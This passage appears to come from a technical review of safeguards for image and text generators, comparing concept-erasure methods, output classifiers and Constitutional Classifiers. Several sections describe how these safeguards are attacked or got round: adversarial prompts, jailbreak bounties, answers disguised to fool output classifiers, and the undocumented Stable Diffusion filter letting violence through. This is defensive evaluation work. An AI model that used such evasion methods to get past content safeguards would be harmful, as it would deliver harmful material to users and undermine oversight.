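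### Lost ability to compose a scene

Even if a model can still draw every harmless object, it may have become worse at combining them. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with safeguards against nudity. They used two standard sets of prompts to check whether colours, shapes, numbers and positions match the request. One example in the paper is "a green banana and a brown dog". The table shows a selection of the results.

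| Method | Nudity removed | Change in average composition score | Two-object prompts drawn correctly | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35.1% | 17.9 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | 32.3% | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | 26.8% | 18.2 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 18.3 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | 24.0% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | 24.2% | 18.8 |
| ADV | 100% | −36.6% | 19.9% | 18.5 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | 0.3% | 73.1 |

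FID misses most of this damage. ADV, which appears to be AdvUnlearn, raised FID by only 0.6 but lost more than a third of its composition score. It often left out the first object when a prompt included several. It did even worse on harmless prompts close to the target. When Komaei Koma and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite unsafe I2P prompts so that "a naked man" became "a man", ADV's images matched the new prompts 65% less well than the original model's, compared with 2% less well for UCE's. EraseDiff removed the target perfectly, but that result means little because the model tended to put a generic figure in the centre whatever the prompt.

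Erasure damaged colour much more than shape. ESD lost 27% of its score for giving objects the right colours and gained 9% on shapes. Results for position are less reliable, because even the unedited model placed objects correctly in only 3.3% of images on one of the two prompt sets. A fall to 2.0% is a large relative drop but involves few images.

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removal and composition. ACE is a clear exception, with 99.5% removal and no loss in its average composition score. But they tested removal on 200 I2P prompts and no adversarial ones, so that figure may overstate ACE's robustness. Editing cross-attention doesn't necessarily ruin composition, since UCE edits only those layers and kept its average score, although it got worse at drawing two objects together.

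### Shifts in gender and ethnicity

An edit can also change which people the model draws when the prompt doesn't specify. Wei and colleagues generated images from neutral prompts such as "a person walking down a street", and from versions that specified a man or a woman, or a White, Black or Asian person. They define bias as

B = average of [sim(neutral, reference) − sim(neutral, group)]

where sim is the similarity of two images. The reference is men for gender and White people for ethnicity. A positive score means that the neutral images look more like the reference group.

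Their results support their claim that ESD consistently amplifies gender bias, but not their claim that it does the same for ethnic bias. When similarity was measured with CLIP, the gender score rose from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the type of concept erased. The score for Black people fell from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028, and the score for Asian people stayed the same or fell. The gender shift nearly disappears with SSIM, which compares the visual structure of images. By that measure, the score was 0.051 before erasure and between 0.046 and 0.052 after. UCE and MACE did not change bias in a consistent direction.

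A lower score isn't always an improvement, either, because the score would approach zero if a damaged model drew much the same person whatever the prompt specified. Such damage might partly explain why bias fell after erasure with FMN, which also reduced the model's success with other objects from 93% to 75%. A more direct test would be to have people label the apparent gender and ethnicity of the figures in neutral images before and after the edit.

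### Misleading speeds and detectors

In the same tests, erased models took up to eight times as long per image as the original. After object erasure, ESD averaged 8.5 seconds per image, UCE 14.7 and MACE 19.2, compared with 2.5 for the unedited model. This seems to contradict the earlier point that weight edits usually add no time per image.

The supplement to *EMMA* resolves the contradiction with figures that don't depend on hardware. ESD, UCE and MACE all need about 35.1 trillion multiply-and-add operations per image, the same as the original model. Wei and colleagues attribute the delays to the software, such as the way ESD swaps networks and UCE's own sampling loop. MACE's times also suggest a software cause, since it took 19.2 seconds after erasing objects but 4.3 after erasing logos. Of the methods based on Stable Diffusion 1.4, only CA, an older fine-tuning method, needed more computation,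 because its sampler ran more steps. A developer should load the edited weights into the original sampling program before measuring speed.

Detectors also become less reliable on erased models. Wei and colleagues compared three detectors' lists of objects with hand-made labels. They divided the number of objects on both lists by the number on either, so a perfect match scores 1. The best detector scored 0.97 on the original model's images and averaged 0.68 on those from erased models. The others fell to 0.51 and 0.37. Part of the drop may come from the prompts, because some of the erased models' images came from indirect descriptions and none of the original's did. Either way, a detector's accuracy on the original model doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on the edited one.

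### From a failure to its cause

The way an erased model fails helps show whether the concept was removed or the model was only steered away from it. The final version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* concludes that most existing methods mainly steer the model away, and the images that replace the concept support this. As the study strengthened gradient ascent or the task vector, the model settled on a consistent substitute, as if the prompt still guided it toward the concept but it could no longer produce it. ESD produced more varied substitutes, as if the prompt no longer guided the model. But consistent substitutes aren't conclusive evidence of removal, because redirecting the model to a fixed replacement would also produce them.

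Each failure suggests a likely cause, which an evaluator can check with a more specific test.

| Failure | Likely cause | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept returns when the prompt describes it | The edit changed the response to the name and little else | Compare the edited and original noise predictions for the description; they should be nearly equal |
| A learned embedding works but adversarial prompts don't | The edit blocks only the kinds of input it was trained on | Repeat the search from several starting points, and for a concept the original never learned |
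| The erased model finishes the original's images | The later denoising steps can still draw the concept | Vary the number of original steps, and repeat with an empty prompt |
| Similar concepts suffer | The edit changed features that they share with the target | Protect those neighbours during the edit and see whether the target returns |
| Single objects look right but combinations fail | The edit disturbed the link between words and regions | Compare attention maps for each object's name before and after |
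| The concept never returns, but harmless images are poor | General damage may be hiding the concept | Fine-tune briefly on harmless images and see whether the concept returns as quality improves |

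## Blocking outputs with a classifier

An output classifier checks what the generator produced, so it can catch unwanted content that guidance failed to prevent or that the model can still generate after weight edits meant to remove it.

### From score to action

A classifier can score an output separately for each kind of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free service that takes text or an image from a developer and returns a score and a flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag. An image with a violence score of 0.62 would pass at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.6. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe outputs but also flags more harmless ones.

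The developer also decides what happens to a flagged output. The service can block it, blur it until the user chooses to look, or generate a replacement. If the service checks the prompt, it can also refuse the request before generating anything. Blurring makes a false alarm only a minor inconvenience, since the user can still see the picture, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to see unsafe content.

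### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

The checker in Stable Diffusion 1.4 came without documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it does. It converts the finished image into a CLIP embedding v and compares v with 17 stored embeddings of unsafe concepts. Each concept cₖ has its own threshold tₖ, and the program replaces the image with a black one if

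cos(v, cₖ) > tₖ for any k

The checker also has three "special care" concepts. If the image is close to one of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds. Lowering a threshold from 0.20 to 0.18, for example, would block an image with a similarity of 0.19 that would otherwise pass.

The code contains only the embeddings, not the words they encode. Rando and colleagues recovered nearly all the words by embedding a long list of candidates and looking for matches. All 17 concepts were sexual, and the three special ones described children. None covered violence or gore, so the checker let both through. The developers said they hid the words to spare users explicit material, but this also made it hard for anyone building on the model to notice that violence and gore weren't covered.

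The checker also often misses nudity that fills only part of a detailed scene, because the embedding summarises the whole picture. About half the images from one such prompt passed. It also raises strange false alarms. It blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a way to catch small offensive areas. Its classifier also starts from a CLIP embedding, but passes it to a small trained network. To make training examples, OpenAI pasted sexual images onto harmless ones, covering a fifth of their area. It also pasted harmless images in the same places, so that the network couldn't learn to detect pasting instead of sexual content. The classifier scores three crops of each picture and keeps the highest score. On 64 hard images, many with small offensive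 areas, the original classifier caught one and the final version caught 50. Better tuning and cleaner training labels also lowered false alarms on another test set from 22% to about 10%.

### Image classifiers that read a written policy

A classifier with fixed categories needs retraining whenever the rules change. Many newer classifiers are vision-language models that take an image and a written policy and check whether the image violates the policy. With different policies, the same model could allow nudity on a medical site and forbid it in a children's app.

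In practice, these models often apply the policy they were trained on. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, QwenGuard-7B, in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. Its F1 was 85% on the benchmark that matches its training data but only 44% on UnsafeBench, a collection of real and generated images. On UnsafeBench's sexual images, Stable Diffusion's old checker had an F1 of 78.5%, compared with 73% for Google's ShieldGemma 2, 45% for Meta's Llama Guard and 89% for Piao and colleagues' own model. Still, a developer who wants to block only one kind of content may be better off with a narrow classifier than a general one.

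*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a model follows the policy it is given. Its benchmark has 2,000 cases but only 265 images, because each image appears with several policies. The policy-shift score is based on pairs of cases that share an image but have different right answers. A pair counts only if the model gets both cases right, so a model that blocks everything scores zero.

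| Classifier | Accuracy | Policy-shift score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5% | 0.13 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |
| People | 89.0% | – | – |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate, so the two specialised classifiers at the top were nearly useless on this benchmark. The benchmark deliberately uses images close to a policy's boundary, so error rates on everyday images should be lower.

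PolicyShiftGuard, which Song and colleagues trained themselves, had the highest overall accuracy because of its results on the half of the test whose policies resemble its training policies. On unfamiliar policies, it was 70% accurate, while Gemini 3 Flash was 78% accurate, though PolicyShiftGuard still had the higher policy-shift score. Its speed is a clearer advantage, since users have to wait for the classifier as well as the generator.

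OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how a large service uses such models. A language model screens the request, and a multimodal model trained to reason about policy then checks the inputs and the finished image. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With one of the two new image models, 77.0% of the prompts produced a safe image, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that the user would have seen.

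The checks caught at most 95% of unsafe images, a figure that assumes every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced one. On the same assumption, the figure is 99% for sexual content but only 78% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. These tests included no harmless requests, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate.

### Checking text as the model writes it

A text service can check the prompt, the answer or both. Some classifiers, such as the open-weight models in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, also read a written policy. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than these models, which can also be slow and expensive to run.

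Users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the developer must decide how often a classifier should check the text. *SentGuard* (2026) compares three intervals. Checking only the complete answer gives the classifier full context, but users must either wait for the answer or see any harmful text before it is checked. Checking every token allows the fastest response but leads to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms. *SentGuard* proposes checking each sentence and holding it in a short buffer until it passes.

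When a classifier checks every token, even a tiny false-alarm rate adds up. If each check had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the classifier would interrupt 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Real errors cluster, so the share would be smaller, but the classifier still needs some protection against isolated spikes in its score.

*FreoStream* (2026) points out that token-level classifiers also have to classify an answer before it is complete. A chemistry lesson and instructions for a weapon may begin identically. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) therefore trains its classifier to forecast how harmful the likely continuations are, so it can intervene before the harmful part appears.

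### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to try to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get a model to answer nearly every harmful question in some field. The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model writes examples of both kinds. The team then translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples and uses them to train two classifiers, one for prompts and one for outputs.

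After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, this estimate gradually changes from the current score to the highest score so far:

p = (1 − ω) · (current score) + ω · (highest score so far)

Here ω rises from 0 to 1. A service can't undo stopping an answer, so one confident mistake spoils the whole answer. Training on the highest score penalises such mistakes.

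Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and the main results for one don't apply to the other. They gave a prototype to human attackers, who could earn up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable.

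One report seemed to succeed at first. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

The improved system used a smaller model, additional harmless training examples and new thresholds. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. The success rate of automated attacks about chemical weapons fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%.

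The 0.38-percentage-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and it applies only to rules about chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic. People with chemistry questions also got more refusals than the average user.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more wrong blocks than right ones. Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 1,000 would lead to unsafe outputs, and its classifier has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches 950 unsafe outputs, misses 50 and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. Only 950 of 10,940 blocks are correct, or 8.7%. In general, the share of correct blocks is

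d·u / (d·u + f·(1 − u))

where u is the share of requests that are unsafe, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half of the blocks to be correct in this example, f would have to fall to about 0.095%.

A second classifier can help by checking only what the first one flags. In the table, the second classifier is assumed to catch 95% of the unsafe outputs it receives. In the last row, the first classifier has a lower threshold, so it flags 99% of unsafe outputs and 5% of safe ones.

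| Setup | Unsafe caught | Unsafe missed | Harmless blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Second check wrongly flags 1% of what it receives | 903 | 97 | 100 | 90% |
| Second check wrongly flags 20% | 903 | 97 | 1,998 | 31% |
| Lower first threshold, second check wrongly flags 1% | 941 | 59 | 500 | 65% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but nearly doubles the misses, because an unsafe output now gets through if either classifier misses it. Lowering the first classifier's threshold prevents most of these added misses. It also sends about 5% of traffic to the second classifier, which is practical if the first one uses little compute.

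The 20% row is probably more realistic than the 1% row when the two classifiers are similar. A picture that gets past one is then likely to get past the other, so a developer should look for a second classifier that makes different mistakes.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put a two-stage check into practice. The earlier system's output classifier didn't see the prompt, so attackers could get the model to disguise its answer as something that looked harmless on its own. They first replaced this classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, making disguises easier to recognise. The disguises also make the model less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

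The final system adds a much cheaper first stage, a linear probe. The probe reads the activations h, which the guarded model has already computed while writing, and estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(wᵀh + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens to avoid reacting to isolated spikes.

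If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The pair works better than either alone because a probe and a separate classifier share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do.

Human attackers again tried to defeat each version, this time by getting it to answer eight questions. An attack counts as serious in the table if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

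| System | Compute (previous system = 100) | Serious attacks found | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less computation than the previous classifiers. In a month-long trial on real requests, it sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If the previous classifiers added about as much computation to the guarded model as the 23.7% measured in 2025, the new system would add less than 1%.

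There is weaker evidence that the final system is also the most robust. If it were only as robust as the exchange classifier alone, attackers would be expected to find 1.75 serious attacks in 198,000 queries, and they found one. Even if it were only as robust as the previous system, attackers would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No one found a universal jailbreak against it in an estimated 1,736 hours, but experts using automated tools outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks against the version with a small and a large classifier.

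Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The improvement seems much smaller in their own table, where their version of the previous system refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate versions.

### Generating again after a block

A false alarm is less annoying if the user gets another picture instead of an error message. The simplest method is to rerun the prompt with new starting noise until an image passes, but this gives unsafe images more chances to get through. Suppose 90% of the images from some prompt are unsafe, the classifier has the 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate given above, and its errors are independent. The user then sees an unsafe image 4.5% of the time without a retry, 8.4% with one retry, and 31% with unlimited retries. A service should therefore limit retries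 or make the next attempt safer.

When DALL·E 3's output classifier flagged an image as sexual, the system resubmitted the prompt and used the classifier to steer the new sampling away from such images. OpenAI reports that on prompts chosen to provoke unintended or borderline sexual images, the rate of such images fell to 0.7%. Because the same classifier steers the sampling and checks the result, the sampler may produce sexual images that the classifier misses. Choi and Yoon avoided this problem by using separate detectors.

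Regeneration also requires generating two images to deliver one. Blocking without regenerating still wastes the computation spent on the blocked image, because an image classifier needs a nearly finished picture. In the million-request example, only about 1% of all images are wasted, so the delay for the user may matter more than the computation. The waste is much larger if attackers send a large share of the requests. Screening prompts before generation avoids some of this waste, but not for indirect prompts like those in I2P.

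### Different failures from guidance

A classifier doesn't change the outputs it lets through. In the example with one classifier, 989,010 harmless requests get their original images and 9,990 get no image. SLD gives every user an image, but even its weakest preset lowers average image quality. A user whose image is wrongly blocked by a classifier can't get it back by accepting slightly lower quality.

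An unsafe image that a classifier misses also reaches the user unchanged, while guidance that only partly works may still have removed the blood or added some clothing. Partial success is useful in a family app but much less useful for weapon instructions, where a slightly vaguer answer could still help, so blocking suits that case better.

Average error rates can also hide large failures on particular subjects, as with the pictures of Trump. A classifier is least reliable on content unlike its training data. Chen and colleagues found that abstract or artistic images were one reason detectors and people disagreed. More varied training data helps, though no training set covers everything users will ask for. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers generally caught more unfamiliar attacks as the team added examples and ways of disguising them.

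Users will complain about false alarms, but someone who wanted an unsafe image is unlikely to report getting one. Checking random outputs also finds few of the unsafe ones that the classifier missed. In the example, only 50 of about 989,000 passed outputs are unsafe, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 0.5 unsafe outputs on average. Reviewing outputs with scores just below the threshold should find more, but not the ones that the classifier confidently rates as safe. To find those, the developer needs a different detector or people who deliberately look for what the classifier misses.

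## The methods compared on the same image model, alone and combined

Many of the results so far come from papers that propose a method and test it against older ones. Chen and colleagues compared 13 existing methods, none of them their own, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used the general settings that each method's inventors recommend, which makes theirs the most neutral comparison available.

### Thirteen methods on the same prompts

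Chen and colleagues used four sets of ordinary prompts: I2P, the 500 prompts from 4chan, 404 other prompts from Lexica, and 30 prompts made by inserting phrases into a fixed template. Each method produced 8,015 images from these prompts. Their VQA detector counted an image as unsafe if it found nudity, violence or horror. Text-based methods got the same list of 14 unwanted words, and image-based methods got 600 images generated from those words. The 501 adversarial prompts described earlier came from the tool Ring-A-Bell.

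The removal columns give the erasure proportion. FID and CLIP scores are for 10,000 harmless captions.

| Method | Removed, ordinary prompts | Removed, adversarial prompts | FID | CLIP score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 71.7% | 34.3% | 26.3 | 25.1 | None |
| SLD-Medium | 58.4% | 32.0% | 24.0 | 25.5 | None |
| SLD-Strong | 80.2% | 73.6% | 27.7 | 24.7 | None |
| SLD-Max | 91.8% | 96.1% | 33.4 | 23.8 | None |
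| ESD-u | 5.4% | 24.4% | 17.8 | 24.7 | 7 minutes |
| UCE | 26.1% | 45.6% | 33.7 | 23.6 | 2 minutes |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 94.0% | 22.2 | 23.2 | 10 hours |
| MACE | 33.5% | 85.0% | 51.2 | 16.4 | 1 minute |

The table has no row for the unprotected model, but SPM's FID of 19.4 gives a rough baseline, because SPM removed only 5.5% of unsafe images and so probably changed the model little. MACE's CLIP score of 16.4 means that many of its images had little to do with their captions.

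The table's two removal columns come from different versions of each method, so the better results on adversarial prompts for every weight edit shown don't establish that those prompts are easier to stop than ordinary ones. One version had to suppress all 14 words at once for the ordinary prompts, while Chen and colleagues used a separate version for each theme of adversarial prompts. The adversarial nudity prompts, for example, were tested on a version aimed only at nudity.

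The FID and CLIP columns describe the models tested on ordinary prompts, so MACE's 85% on adversarial prompts didn't come from the model with the FID of 51. MACE's three single-theme versions had FIDs between 17.5 and 21.2. UCE's FID also fell, from 33.7 to about 19 or 20, when it erased only one theme.

### The nudity versions alone

Chen and colleagues also ran the single-theme versions on ordinary prompts, which allows a fairer comparison. The next table covers only the versions aimed at nudity.

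| Method | Nudity removed, I2P | Nudity removed, adversarial prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 83% | 6% | 20.4 | 25.9 |
| SLD-Medium | 67% | 3% | 20.0 | 25.9 |
| SLD-Max | 97% | 94% | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| ESD-u | 64% | 44% | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| UCE | 65% | 49% | 18.9 | 26.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 92% | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| MACE | 65% | 92% | 21.2 | 23.9 |

Negative prompts and SLD-Medium worked fairly well on I2P but did almost nothing against the adversarial prompts. UCE and ESD-u lost some of their effect on the adversarial prompts. AdvUnlearn and MACE did better on them than on I2P, perhaps because the adversarial prompts signal nudity much more strongly, which gives an edit tied to the prompt more to act on. SLD-Max removed the most nudity in both tests, and its images matched harmless captions better than those from AdvUnlearn or MACE, though its FID was slightly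 worse.

SLD-Max's lead was larger for horror. On I2P, SLD-Max removed 90% of the horror, AdvUnlearn's horror version 45%, and UCE's 5%. On the 4chan prompts, MACE's horror version produced 25% more horror than the original model. The detector tends to flag unclear faces, which may account for some of that increase.

Chen and colleagues ranked the methods on several measures, looked for those with few bad ranks, and concluded that SLD-Medium and AdvUnlearn are the most stable choices overall. But SLD-Medium is a poor choice for a service that expects attacks, since it let through 97% of the nudity from adversarial prompts.

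### Why other tests rank the methods differently

ESD-u's 5.4% is hard to reconcile with its inventors' result, an 83% reduction in nudity at the same strength, η = 1. Chen and colleagues attribute this to settings that need tuning for each concept, but their figures support that explanation only in part. With "nudity" as the only target word and no other change in settings, ESD-u removed 72% of the nudity on I2P, while its versions for violence and horror removed between 2% and 18% of their targets.

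The overall score also puts a method that handles only nudity at a disadvantage, because a picture that loses its nudity but still looks disturbing counts as unsafe. The experts labeled 15.5% of I2P images as showing nudity and 41% as unsafe in some way, so a method that removed all nudity and nothing else would have an erasure proportion of at most 38%. ESD-u's 6.4% on I2P is far lower, which suggests that training on all 14 words at once also weakened its erasure of nudity.

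A different detector can reverse the order. Cai and colleagues give figures for I2P, taken from an earlier paper, in which the Q16 detector flagged 12% of ESD's images, against 36% for the original model. That is a reduction of about two thirds. SLD did worse than ESD in six of the seven categories. (The overall figure they print for SLD, 35.6%, must be a mistake, because six of its seven category rates are below 23%.)

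Kil and colleagues ran their nudity test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts. They rated the images with their four-way judge, which agreed with people on 83% of 328 images. The table compares the fall in fully unsafe images with Chen and colleagues' erasure proportions for nudity.

| Method | Chen and colleagues | Kil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SLD-Medium | 3% | −20% |
| SLD-Max | 94% | 38% |
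| ESD | 44% | 73% |
| UCE | 49% | 2% |

The two studies' results differ on nearly everything except SLD-Medium's weakness. The studies used different Ring-A-Bell prompts and different judges, and the second column doesn't count partly unsafe images. The wording of the target may matter even more for SLD. Chen and colleagues' nudity version had four words to avoid, and, as shown above, SLD's success with sexual content depends heavily on whether its list also covers other harms.

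Kil and colleagues' judge found no fully unsafe images from RECE, the repeated version of UCE, on these prompts, but it classed 46% of the images as irrelevant to the request. An ordinary nudity detector would probably have passed most of those irrelevant images as safe.

AdvUnlearn's result is better supported than SLD-Max's because attacks on AdvUnlearn succeeded only 1.4% of the time in the tests that accompanied TEA, which used other prompts. Before relying on SLD-Max, a developer should test it with the exact word list the service will use.

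### Does high security rule out guidance?

Chen and colleagues advise against negative prompts and SLD wherever security matters most, because users can bypass sampling-time methods with "simple code modifications". They recommend AdvUnlearn and MACE instead, although SLD-Max removed more unsafe content from adversarial prompts (96%, compared with 94% for AdvUnlearn and 85% for MACE).

This threat doesn't exist in a closed service, where users can't change the sampling code. In an open-weight release, it applies to the alternatives too, since users can restore the original text encoder to undo AdvUnlearn, or download the unedited model instead of MACE's version. Chen and colleagues' advice is therefore right about where guidance fails, but it overrates the alternatives.

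### Adding guidance to an erased model

If weight edits and guidance fail on different prompts, using both should help. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, using DUO, which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe images. For each target, they made several erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different values of β, where a lower β means stronger erasure. They then added SLD-Medium or SAFREE, first with ordinary lists of unwanted words and then with a negative embedding learned from the erased model.

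The figures are defence success rates, the percentage of images in which a detector found nothing unsafe.

| Target and β | DUO alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | With SLD, learned embedding | With SAFREE, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, 500 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 97.9 | 96.8 |
| Nudity, 1,000 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 98.9 | 95.8 |
| Nudity, 2,000 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 93.7 | 94.7 |
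| Violence, 500 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 93.3 |
| Violence, 1,000 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 94.7 |
| Violence, 2,000 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 76.0 | 83.3 |

For nudity at β = 1,000, ordinary SLD added nothing, and SAFREE seemed to make things slightly worse, lowering the share of safe images from 71.6% to 68.4%. The nudity test had only 95 prompts, so that drop is three images and could easily be chance. The learned embedding raised the share to 98.9%, a gain of 26 images that is very unlikely to be chance. The paper's title is too strong, because ordinary SLD clearly helped the lightly erased model on the 150-prompt violence test, raising the number of safe images from 28 to 87.

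Shin and colleagues say the failures occur because an erased model no longer responds to the words for the unwanted content. SLD's push is proportional to e(unsafe) − e(empty), the difference those words make to the noise prediction. For example, if erasure reduces this difference from 0.30 to 0.03 in one entry of the latent, SLD's push in that entry shrinks to a tenth of its earlier size, even though the model may still draw nudity from some other input.

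The remedy uses textual inversion, a technique attackers also use, to learn an embedding from unsafe images. SLD or SAFREE then steers away from that embedding instead of from words. Learning the embedding took about 15 minutes per model, using 77 nude or 150 violent images. An embedding learned at β = 500 also worked at β = 2,000, where it raised nudity defence to 90.5% with SLD and 96.8% with SAFREE. But the embedding is also an effective attack. When Shin and colleagues gave it to the original model as a prompt, the model drew a harmful image, so developers who use such an embedding should keep it secret.

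SLD may have failed on nudity simply because of the prompts, whatever DUO had done to the model. The nudity prompts came from Ring-A-Bell, and Chen and colleagues found that SLD-Medium removed only 3% of the nudity from such prompts even on an unedited model. The violence prompts came from I2P, where it removed 88% of the violence. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of DUO, one would have to run SLD on the unedited model with the same 95 prompts.

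SAFREE's results are stronger evidence of a conflict, because SAFREE works against Ring-A-Bell prompts on the unedited model. But Shin and colleagues' explanation fits SAFREE less well. DUO trains the image network and leaves the text encoder alone, so SAFREE removes the same part of the prompt as it does without DUO. Perhaps the same prompts get past both DUO and SAFREE because they carry nudity in parts of the embedding that the listed words don't cover.

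### The price of the learned embedding

The learned embedding also moved images further from the original model's output. Shin and colleagues measure similarity as 1 − LPIPS, so identical images score 1. At β = 1,000 on nudity, the score was 0.77 for DUO alone, 0.63 with SLD and the learned embedding, and 0.59 with SAFREE and the learned embedding. Some of this loss is unavoidable because removing nudity changes the picture. Shin and colleagues didn't test harmless prompts, so the effect on ordinary requests is unknown.

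A developer could have got part of the gain without guidance by erasing more strongly, with a lower β. On nudity, SLD with the learned embedding reached 93.7% at β = 2,000, with a similarity of 0.71, while DUO alone reached 92.6% at β = 500, with a similarity of 0.70. On the violence model, ordinary SLD at β = 2,000 gave 58% with a similarity of 0.83, and DUO alone at β = 1,000 gave 61% with a similarity of 0.82.

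The learned embedding is most useful once stronger erasure stops helping. On violence, DUO alone reached at most 75.3%, at a similarity of 0.63. SAFREE with the learned embedding reached 94.7% at 0.68, which is better on both measures.

### When failure rates multiply

Developers often estimate the effect of two safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. If each misses 10% of unsafe requests, the pair should miss 1%. The correct formula is

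P(both miss) = P(A misses) · P(B misses, given that A missed)

The second factor equals B's ordinary failure rate only if B's failures are independent of A's. They usually aren't, because some requests are hard for almost any safeguard.

Suppose 90% of unsafe requests are easy to catch and 10% are hard. Each of two safeguards misses 2% of the easy requests and 90% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group. Each safeguard alone then misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 90% = 10.8% of all unsafe requests. Together they miss 0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 81% = 8.1%, about seven times the 1.2% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. An attacker who sends only hard requests gets past both safeguards 81% of the time.

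Combining guidance with a weight edit can miss more unsafe images than the better method does alone, because each changes the conditions under which the other works. This can't happen with two safeguards that only accept or block finished images. DUO at β = 1,000 missed 28% of the nudity prompts, and in the tests of *Decoupled Safety Control*, SAFREE alone also missed 28% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss about 8%, but Shin and colleagues measured 32%. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

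Combining two forms of guidance is just as unpredictable. Kil and colleagues combined SAFREE with each of two methods that steer away from unsafe example images, SGF and Safe Denoiser. Adding SGF lowered the share of fully unsafe images on the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts from 11.4% to 7.6%, a difference of three images, but raised it from 21.2% to 25.8% on another adversarial set. On 420 I2P prompts, SAFREE alone gave an acceptable image 54.5% of the time. This rose to 57.6% with Safe Denoiser and fell to 49.5% with SGF.

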